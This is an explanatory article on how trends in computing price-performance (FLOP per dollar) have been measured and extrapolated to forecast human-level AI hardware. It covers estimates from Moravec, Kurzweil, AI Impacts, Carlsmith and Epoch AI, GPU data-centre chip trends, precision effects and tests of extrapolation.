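# Extrapolating hardware price-performance: FLOP per dollar trends and AI timelines

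## How a price trend becomes a date

The price of computation has fallen for about a century, and fastest since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. Forecasters have used this trend to predict when artificial intelligence will arrive. They estimate how much computation a machine would need to match a human brain, look up its current price, and work out how many years of falling prices would make it affordable. This gives a date for the hardware, but a date for AI also requires an argument about software.

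### Units and growth rates

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a format much like scientific notation. Engineers give a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s (some sources write FLOPS). Price-performance is computing performance per unit of money, and it has two easily confused versions. FLOP/s per dollar is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price. FLOP per dollar is the total number of operations a dollar buys, so it depends on how long the hardware lasts, or on the rental price if the user rents. A machine that delivers 10 billion (10¹⁰) FLOP/s per dollar and runs continuously for three years, about 95 million seconds, does close to 10¹⁸ FLOP for every dollar of its price.

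Speed also depends on numeric precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. The common choices are 64 bits (double precision), 32 bits (single precision) and 16 bits. Chips do more operations per second at lower precision, so the price of computation at 16 bits is not directly comparable with the price at 32 bits.

Moore's law differs from all of these quantities because it counts components and doesn't include price. Gordon Moore noted in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip could double every 24 months. Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that speed per unit cost is a better measure to track, because it also reflects improvements in computer design. People also use Moore's name loosely for falling prices, sometimes as "price-performance Moore's Law".

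Suppose price-performance grows by the same percentage every year, and let R be the yearly multiple, so that 16% growth means R = 1.16. After t years a dollar buys Rᵗ times as much as before. Setting Rᵗ equal to 2, or to 10, and taking logarithms gives

doubling time = log 2 / log R

tenfold time = log 10 / log R

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4.7 years | 15.5 years |
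| 26% | 3.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 78% | 1.2 years | 4.0 years |

The price of a given computing speed halves in the time price-performance takes to double, but the annual percentage changes differ. If the price falls 30% in a year, a dollar buys 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as much speed, a 43% increase in price-performance.

Charts of the trend nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. If price-performance grows by the same factor R each year, the points form a straight line with slope log R. Forecasters extrapolate by extending this line until it reaches the level they care about.

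### The early dates

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. By his estimate, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain figure, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is loose because little besides the match result supports that value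 for Kasparov's efficiency.

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec did not expect anyone to use one to imitate a single person. He set the affordable price of a machine "brain" at about $1,000. His curve of computing power per dollar bent upward even on a logarithmic axis, as the doubling time fell from two years in the period after World War II to about one year in the late 1990s. At the late-1990s pace, he expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

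The forecast date depends heavily on the $1,000 threshold. Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, pointed out that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour, hundreds of times less than its labour could earn. Grace thought someone would build the machine by the time it cost $1 million, and using that threshold brings the date forward by a bit over a decade. Grace also converted Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and found that this much computing cost around $3 an hour in 2015. If Moravec's estimate was right, affordable hardware had already arrived. Moravec, however, had pushed his forecast back in 2009, allowing another 20 or 30 years, seemingly because he thought cost reductions had slowed since 1990.

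Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2001, he predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he used an estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second and gave a date of around 2020.

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated when a project could simulate a human brain in working detail, which may take far more computation than matching its abilities. They estimated that a network of simple spiking neurons needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model of the electrical activity inside each neuron 10²², and a model that also follows the cell's chemistry 10²⁵. Based on the price trend in supercomputers, a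 $1 million machine would reach those three levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044. Based on the trend in commodity computers, it would reach them in 2042, 2068 and 2087.

The two sets of dates differ largely because Sandberg and Bostrom had supercomputers improving tenfold every 3.7 years and commodity machines every 6.4. But the supercomputer dates also look too early on the roadmap's own figures. They appear to start from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million, not $1 million. Correcting for the price requires two more tenfold improvements, which take a little over seven years and move the 2019 date to about 2026.

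### AI Impacts' calculation

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) reduces the method to one formula. "Human-level hardware" is its term for hardware that performs as many computations as a human brain at no more than a human's cost. Let H be the FLOP/s per dollar at which that happens, C the FLOP/s per dollar available now, and T the number of years until the one reaches the other. Growth at the yearly multiple R means that C × Rᵀ = H, and so

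T = log(H/C) / log(R)

H depends on an estimate of the brain's performance. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* bases its estimate on the spikes that neurons send one another, which are easier to count than the brain's "operations" because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. It multiplies the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons (1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴), by an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals per second. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is a benchmark that measures how fast a computer passes messages along the links of a large random network, so it gives a common unit for comparing the brain with a supercomputer.

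AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts an estimate of the brain's communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers had a median ratio of 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. If a brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 1 × 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains and computers have similar ratios, and this assumption is probably the weakest step in the reasoning.

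The other input to H is a wage. Paying a human $100 an hour, around the clock, for the three years that computing hardware often lasts costs about $2.6 million. Dividing the brain estimate by that amount gives 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

For C, AI Impacts used its page *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), updated with figures for November 2017. A billion FLOP/s then cost between $0.03 and $3, so a dollar bought 0.3 to 30 billion FLOP/s. The low price came from the theoretical peak speeds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. The high price matched both the cost of top supercomputers and AI Impacts' own GPU estimate from 2015, which was 10 to 100 times its new GPU estimate. The group did not believe that prices had fallen so far in two years and attributed the discrepancy to error and noise.

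R ranges from 1.16 to 1.78. The high value corresponds to a tenfold improvement every four years, the rate of the preceding quarter century. The low value corresponds to a tenfold improvement every 16 years, the slow end of what AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found for GPUs up to 2017.

With R = 1.16, the formula gives a range of −14 to 41 years. The early end assumes a low brain estimate and cheap hardware (H/C = 0.13), and its negative value means the threshold was already 14 years in the past. The late end assumes a high brain estimate and expensive hardware (H/C = 433). Slow growth widens the range at both ends. With R = 1.78, the early end would be only about three and a half years in the past.

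AI Impacts warned against reading much into the width of the −14 to 41 year range, since it combines several rough intervals. Using full probability distributions instead of end points, the group got −14 to 22 years with the same brain estimate and −31 to 99 years with a much wider one. It weighted the narrow version 60% and the wide version 40%. It published odds of 30% that human-level hardware already existed in 2017, 45% that it would arrive by 2040, and 25% that it would come later.

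### What moves the answer

Kurzweil wrote that being wrong by orders of magnitude about the brain's computing capacity would shift his dates by relatively few years. That holds if price-performance doubles every year, as he believed, because each factor of ten then shifts the date by 3.3 years, but at 16% annual growth the shift is more than 15 years.

| Growth per year | Years to close the 433-fold gap | Shift across the 34-fold brain range | Shift across the wide brain range |
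|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 41 | 24 | 178 |
| 49% | 15 | 9 | 66 |
| 78% | 10.5 | 6 | 46 |

The wide range in the last column comes from AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015), which puts the brain anywhere between 10^13.5 (about 3 × 10¹³) and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At 2015 prices, that much computing costs between $2 and $700 billion an hour. The growth rate can move the date for the largest gap by 30 years, but the brain estimate can move it by 46 years even when growth is fast. The two errors compound because each factor of ten in the brain estimate adds more years when growth is slow.

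The top of that range, 10²⁵, is Sandberg and Bostrom's requirement for simulating the chemistry of every cell. It matters only if a machine has to copy the brain at that level to do what the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked a more useful question for this purpose, which is how much computation would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software. The brain can inform that estimate without anyone having to say how much computation its activity is "equivalent" to.

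Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on a count of signals between cells. If each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross the brain's synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he argued that learning and the brain's other forms of signalling probably do not add much to that. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stressed that the science is far from settled. Still, his reasoning makes the upper end of AI Impacts' wide range look improbable, and it suggests that AI Impacts' narrower estimate of 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ is somewhat high.

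### The same comparison with a newer chip

The following calculation is new, not AI Impacts', and applies the 2017 threshold to the price of a recent chip. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of storage costs for AI-generated images and music, lists Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPU at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. That is about 5.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, inside the human-level range of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰. The $2.6 million that would pay a human for three years buys 65 of these chips, with a combined 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or so. To pass the top of the range, FLOP/s per dollar would have to rise by a further factor of 2.3, which would take about six years at 16% annual growth or about a year and a half at 78%.

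This comparison is generous. The speed is a theoretical peak that real programs do not reach, and AI Impacts estimated that such figures run from somewhat optimistic to ten times too high. The 2,250 trillion figure does exclude sparsity, a shortcut that doubles Nvidia's headline speeds and that hardly anyone uses, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The price is approximate and covers only the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*, Nvidia's chief executive put this generation of chips at $30,000 to $40,000, but the company prefers to sell whole systems. When AI Impacts priced a complete server in 2015, it cost 36% more than the processors inside. Adjusting for both that 36% and a tenfold overstatement of speed gives 0.41 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, at the bottom edge of the human-level range. Electricity would add roughly another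 10% to the cost.

The comparison also doesn't adjust for inflation, which makes the chip look worse, because a higher wage would justify a more expensive machine and so lower the threshold. The B200 figure is less than twice the top of the 2017 range, but that difference doesn't measure progress since 2017. The 2017 figure came from 32-bit peak speeds on a list that included gaming cards, while the B200 is a data-centre product running at 16 bits.

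The wait depends heavily on which of Carlsmith's figures is used. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a single B200 has more than twice the required peak speed. If it takes 10²¹, the buyer needs about 440,000 B200s, at a cost of $18 billion. That cost would take 15 years to fall to $2.6 million if FLOP per dollar grew 78% a year, or 59 years if it grew 16%.

### Why the date is not a date for AI

AI Impacts defined software as human-level when it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. A machine with both human-level hardware and human-level software could do what a brain does at the same cost. But AI Impacts never claimed that human-level hardware would bring human-level AI with it. Better software can make up for worse hardware, and the reverse, so human-level AI could come before the hardware date or well after it. The two dates should roughly coincide only if hardware matters much more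 than software.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, argued that the growth of computing power determines how quickly machines become intelligent. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, AI researchers bought ever cheaper computers as their funding shrank, so the power available to individual programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Once that power began to rise in the 1990s, machines started to read text and recognise speech. Kurzweil was more guarded and called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which he thought was also progressing exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with the hardware trend, so his argument doesn't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

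The hardware date carries some information about how much AI depends on algorithms. Grace described two extremes. In one, the brain runs on easy algorithms, and AI follows almost as soon as someone can afford enough hardware. In the other, the brain depends on algorithmic secrets that no realistic amount of hardware can replace. Passing the hardware threshold with no human-level AI in sight would count against the first. AI Impacts thought there was a 30% chance that the threshold had been passed by 2017, so it treated its result as mild evidence that human-level AI requires more than hardware.

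Carlsmith adapted the software objection to machine learning. Having hardware that can run a system is not enough, because someone must first train it, and training means running it a great many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games against itself. Training also turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. A forecast that includes the cost of training a system, and not just of running it, therefore accounts for part of the software problem. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his brain estimates to make this kind of forecast.

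## What records of chip speeds and prices show

Published estimates of annual growth in price-performance range from about 15% to about 80%. They differ mostly because researchers counted different operations on different machines, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which operations and machines it covers.

### Computers since the 1940s

The longest series comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in *The Progress of Computing* (2001) that growth averaged 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a compilation of long-run series, Nordhaus found growth of under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980.

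No single benchmark runs on both a 1940s computer and a modern PC, so Nordhaus used a formula of Moravec's that estimates how much information a machine handles per second from its word length, its memory and the time it takes to add and multiply. For cost, he spread the purchase price over the machine's life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. The index links several benchmarks across a factor of trillions, so errors could have accumulated. A colleague checked it by timing a Dell PC on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Nordhaus reported in *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* (2007) that the PC was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person calculating by hand according to this test, and 4.1 × 10¹¹ times according to the index. This later version covers 235 machines and gives growth as logarithmic rates. In ordinary percentages,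 which are higher, price-performance grew 45% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 90% a year from then until 2006.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap drew on a list of processor prices compiled by John McCallum. In that data, instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014) extended an older series to 2014 and found that instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every five years since 1940, and every four years since 2000.

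The three estimates of five to six years share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. AI Impacts noted that Nordhaus's 2001 series and Muehlhauser and Rieber's both come largely from Moravec. Nordhaus's 2007 version took its figures up to 2003 from McCallum, whose data Sandberg and Bostrom also used.

The evidence is also thin after 2002. AI Impacts' headline estimate was that price-performance had grown tenfold every four years over the preceding quarter century, but only two data series supported that rate after 2002. One was Muehlhauser and Rieber's, which seems to cover only general-purpose processors (CPUs) and to fall off sharply in its last few years. The other was a Wikipedia list that AI Impacts called dubious after trying for half an hour to confirm the newest entry without success.

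### Graphics chips up to 2021

By 2017, GPUs were the cheapest source of computation, so AI Impacts measured their progress separately. Using 32-bit peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia, it found that the best performance per dollar was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. It checked this against archived price lists from Passmark, a benchmarking site that scores chips on a test program, and found a tenfold gain every 12 years. Both rates were far slower than the tenfold gain every four years, though neither series slowed down between 2011 and 2017.

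Asya Bergal repeated the exercise with many more prices in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), which uses 38,138 Passmark prices for 352 GPUs from 2011 to early 2020. At regular intervals, Bergal discarded the cheapest 5% of offers, which were often one-off bargains, and recorded the cheapest chip that remained. At the rates she found, FLOPS per dollar would grow tenfold in 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Nvidia's Tensor Cores, circuits for the matrix arithmetic in machine learning, perform only fused multiply-adds.

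Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware, thought Bergal's samples were too small, since the fused multiply-add trend rested on nine data points. They merged two existing datasets into one of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and fitted a line through all of them instead of following the cheapest. At 32-bit precision, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 chips that machine-learning researchers had used in well-known work, and 2.95 years for the 57 chips that offered the best value in the month of their release. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the machine-learning figure partly reflected labs buying better chips over time, and they settled on an estimate of about 2.5 years.

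### Data-centre chips

AI companies now buy most of their computation as specialised data-centre chips, and the two most recent studies focus on them. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025. They found launch prices for only 68, since Nvidia rarely publishes them and large buyers negotiate their own. For those chips, speed per dollar grew 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% at 32 bits. Gigabytes of memory per dollar grew only 9% a year, and memory bandwidth per dollar grew 8%, where bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of memory.

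Part of the 41% annual growth in 16-bit price-performance came from a one-off change in chip design. Nvidia chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed for older chips. The new hardware, followed by Tensor Cores in 2017, then raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. At 41% a year, price-performance grows about 470-fold in 18 years. Without the tenfold gain, the remaining growth is about 24% a year. This adjustment is crude, because Tensor Cores are a real improvement for anyone training a neural network, but it indicates how much the design change contributed to the trend.

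Epoch AI (2026) measured what customers bought instead of what manufacturers released. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it combined estimated sales of 24 chip models:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here i is a chip model, and TPP (Total Processing Performance) is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The formula divides the total performance of all chips sold by the total spent on them, so each model counts in proportion to its sales. The inflation-adjusted result rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still shows that rate.

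Price-performance grew unevenly. It rose 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly chose Nvidia's H100, and then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, took over. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose only about 2%. Because the series covers little more than one change of generation, the interval of 36% to 66% may be too narrow as a guide to the longer trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

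Multiplying by bit width is meant to stop a chip from looking better just because it uses shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300, for example, does 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. Both come to 36,000 trillion bit-operations, so switching to 8 bits does not improve the chip's measured performance. The correction fails when speed more than doubles as the bits halve. At 4 bits the B300 reaches 14,000 trillion operations, or 56,000 trillion bit-operations. Epoch appears to have used the 4-bit speed for the GB300, a version of the same chip. At that speed, Epoch's performance-per-dollar figure implies a price of about $39,000, whereas the 8-bit speed would imply an unlikely $25,000. Using the 8-bit speed would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 by about a fifth.

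Google didn't sell its chips during the period, so Epoch AI priced them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. Measured this way, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but it would have had no advantage if Google had sold it at 2.5 times its cost. Amazon's Trainium2 benefits in the same way. The effect on the overall trend is small, since the v6e and Trainium2 together made up about 5% of spending at the end of 2025.

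### The rates in common units

All rates are for price-performance, and times are in years.

| Source | Measure and period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2001) | Computers, 1940–2001 | 55% | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Nordhaus (2001) | 1960s and 1970s | under 30% | over 2.6 | over 8.8 |
| Nordhaus (2001) | After 1980 | about 80% | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Nordhaus (2007) | 1945–1980 | 45% | 1.9 | 6.2 |
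| Nordhaus (2007) | 1980–2006 | 90% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Instructions per second | 51% | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | 35% | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Instructions per second, 1940–2014 | 56% | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Instructions per second, 2000–2014 | 78% | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| AI Impacts (2017) | Best-value GPUs, 32-bit | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 | 10–16 |
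| AI Impacts (2020) | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit, 2011–2020 | 15% | 5.1 | 17 |
| AI Impacts (2020) | Cheapest GPUs, 16-bit, 2015–2020 | 26% | 3.0 | 10 |
| AI Impacts (2020) | Same, fused multiply-add | 58% | 1.5 | 5 |
| Epoch AI (2022) | 470 GPUs, 32-bit, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI (2022) | Machine-learning GPUs | 40% | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Epoch AI (2022) | Best-value GPU each month | 26% | 3.0 | 9.8 |
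| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit, 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same, memory size | 9% | 8.0 | 27 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same, memory bandwidth | 8% | 9.2 | 31 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | AI chips sold, bit-adjusted, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 |

### Why the studies disagree

Numerical precision makes the most difference to the measured gains. The extreme case is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who in 2024 presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the comparison is between 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a 2016 chip and 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on a 2024 one. The newer figure also includes a doubling from sparsity. Correcting for sparsity and bit width reduces the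 gain to about 130-fold, without accounting for the newer chip's higher price.

Precision also accounts for most of the gap between Epoch's older work and the Nvidia study. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared their per-dollar rates with those Epoch had published by 2024. Their rate at 32 bits was 31%, almost identical to Epoch's 30%. At 16 bits it was 41%, compared with Epoch's 30%, partly because Epoch had put Tensor Core speeds in a separate series and partly because Epoch covered a much wider range of hardware.

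Estimates of growth in performance per dollar also depend on which chips are included. Bergal followed the cheapest computation on sale, while Hobbhahn and Besiroglu averaged over every model. When the latter two restricted their sample to the best-value chips, growth fell from 33% to 26% a year, much closer to AI Impacts' results. Nvidia's top model each year gained speed faster than the rest of its range, but its price rose 23% a year, compared with 15% for the whole range, so its performance per dollar improved slightly less. A sales-weighted average also depends on which chips buyers are allowed to have. In early 2025, about a tenth of spending in Epoch's data went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had cut down to comply with US export rules and that gave a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

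The measured trend also depends on which prices are used. Bergal found that 32-bit price-performance took 12.5 years to grow tenfold using launch prices, and 17 years using later retail prices for the same chips. The different start dates explain only about a year of that gap. Bergal preferred the later prices because chips get cheaper after launch, but a company buying thousands of chips doesn't pay the retail price. Nordhaus used the prices of whole computers, whose other parts probably weren't getting cheaper as quickly as the processor. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809.

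Inflation explains some of the difference between the two newest rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch's 49% becomes 45%, which is fairly close to their 41% given that one trend covers 18 years and the other covers three.

### Was the 2017 slowdown real?

AI Impacts inferred a slowdown by comparing growth rates based on different measures. The earlier rate, tenfold every four years, came mostly from instructions per second on CPUs, and the later one from 32-bit FLOP/s on GPUs. A fairer test would use the same measure throughout and check whether its growth rate changed.

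In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) fitted a trend to the 32-bit price-performance of Epoch's 470 GPUs, letting the slope change at the start of 2015. Price-performance grew 39% a year before 2015 and 21% a year afterward, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 30% for the later rate. (Their paper gives declines in cost of "14%" and "8%" a year, but those are changes in a base-10 logarithm.) The break is statistically significant, but its date is uncertain. Coyle and Hampton chose 2015 to space their breakpoints evenly, and the abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), puts the slowdown at 2010.

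CPU progress slowed as well. Coyle and Hampton measured it using benchmark scores from real applications, so precision doesn't explain the slowdown. Averaged over four benchmarks, CPU price-performance grew 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% from 2005 to 2015 and 3% from 2015 to 2022. The last figure is probably too low, because one benchmark, for single floating-point tasks, got more expensive to run after 2015. Without it, the average is about 9%.

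For GPUs, though, the 32-bit count became misleading from 2016, when Nvidia gave more of the limited space on its chips to 16-bit arithmetic. AI Impacts had already seen a similar shift from 64-bit to 32-bit. Its 64-bit series made no progress for five years and then got worse, and it set that series aside because manufacturers seemed to be sacrificing 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed. A series at one precision will tend to rise quickly while designers favour that precision and stall once they move on, even if chips as a whole improve steadily. Bergal suggested that 16-bit prices were falling fast partly because 16-bit hardware was "catching up".

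Epoch's bit-adjusted measure partly avoids this problem. By that measure, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's 2016 P100, after adjusting for inflation. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years, more than twice the 32-bit rate after 2015. This estimate compares only two chips, and the GB300 benefits from its unusually high 4-bit speed, but if the improvement were a third smaller, growth would still be above 40% a year.

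Growth did slow compared with the 1980s and 1990s, when it was 80% a year or more. No GPU series with a decent sample comes close to that rate. Compared with Sandberg and Bostrom's 35% a year for FLOP/s since the 1940s, there was hardly any slowdown. AI Impacts' estimate of 15% to 26% was too low for machine learning because it counted operations that AI developers were moving away from. In the eight years after 2017, price-performance would grow about 100-fold at the old pace of tenfold every four years, 24-fold at 49% a year, and less than fivefold at the 32-bit rate of 21%.

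## Whether the trend is slowing and how far it can be trusted

A forecaster can test extrapolation by extending a price trend from a past date, using only the prices known then, and comparing the result with later prices. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and polystyrene.

### Testing extrapolation on past technologies

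Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a steady amount plus a random shock:

log pₜ = log pₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here pₜ is the cost in year t, μ is the drift (negative when the cost is falling), nₜ is a shock with standard deviation K, and logarithms are natural. Shocks are permanent in this model, unlike in an ordinary trend line. If the price is unusually high, a trend-line forecast has it falling back to the line, whereas a random-walk forecast starts from the latest price.

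A forecast τ years ahead goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks pile up, and the forecaster has estimated the drift from only m past yearly changes, so any mistake in it repeats every year. Together these give

variance of the error in log cost = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The squared errors of real forecasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because shocks tend to carry over from one year into the next. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for the carry-over:

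variance = K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

With one adjustment, setting θ to 0.63 to best match the observed errors, the formula tracked how errors grew across 6,391 forecasts. The forecasts reached up to 20 years ahead, and each used just six years of prices. Longer price histories gave better forecasts. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few of the records are long enough to check this.

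The test probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would be in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power. A forecaster partway through those records would not have known which technologies to drop.

For example, their transistor data cover 38 years, with a drift of −0.50 and K = 0.24. The central forecast is that the cost per transistor falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over ten years. With m = 37 and τ = 10, the standard deviation of the error is 1.15, so the 95% interval runs from a 16-fold to a 1,400-fold fall. The central forecast for the time needed to reach a 148-fold fall is ten years, with a range of roughly six and a half to 16.

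AI chips have a shorter history, so the uncertainty is larger. Suppose their price-performance keeps growing at 41% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured over 18 years, and yearly shocks are as large as they were for transistors. The central forecast for the next decade is then a 31-fold gain, with a 95% interval from 2.6-fold to about 370-fold. Most of the differences between published growth rates fall well within that interval.

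### Time or cumulative production

Moore's law, in the general form used here, relates cost to the date. Under Wright's law, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The formula is cost = a × Q⁻ᵇ, where Q is cumulative production and a and b are constants.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that the two laws can be compatible. If production grows exponentially, so does cumulative production, and Wright's law then predicts the same exponential fall in cost as Moore's law. Production of most technologies in these datasets grew roughly exponentially for long periods, which makes the laws hard to tell apart. Nagy and colleagues compared them in 2013 on data very close to Farmer and Lafond's, and Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie. *How well do experience curves predict technological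 progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law gave a large error, the other usually gave a similar error in the same direction.

The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters more for the future of AI chips, because their production is growing at a pace that will be hard to sustain. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Together with Epoch's 49% annual growth in price-performance, this implies that the price of computation falls 26% with each doubling of output. If output growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, price-performance growth would fall to about 19% a year under Wright's law but stay at 49% under Moore's law. Three years of data are far too few to fit an experience curve, and causation runs both ways, since faster chips themselves raise the amount of computing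 power sold. But if Wright's law holds, anyone who extrapolates the recent rate is also assuming that the boom in chip production continues.

### Which gains can continue

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, attributes recent progress mainly to better chip architecture, denser transistors and lower numeric precision.

Lower precision offers the smallest remaining gains. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which makes computation roughly four to eight times faster. Epoch AI judges that the industry had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that the formats have little or no room to shrink further. Even a workable one-bit format would be only two halvings below four bits. This limit hardly affects Epoch's 49% growth rate, which already adjusts for bit width, but it does affect series that compare each chip at its fastest setting.

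Comparing two Nvidia chips shows roughly how much each source of improvement has contributed. Epoch AI reports that the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 and did 17 times as much computation per dollar. That makes it about 100 times as fast, which fits the chips' specifications if the H100 uses half as many bits as the P100 (16 against 32, or 8 against 16). Lower precision therefore contributed a factor of two, Tensor Cores (Nvidia's matrix circuits) contributed roughly another factor of five, and everything else, including denser transistors, contributed the remaining factor of ten. Because the price rose sixfold, computation per dollar would have improved less than twofold in six years without the changes in precision and matrix hardware.

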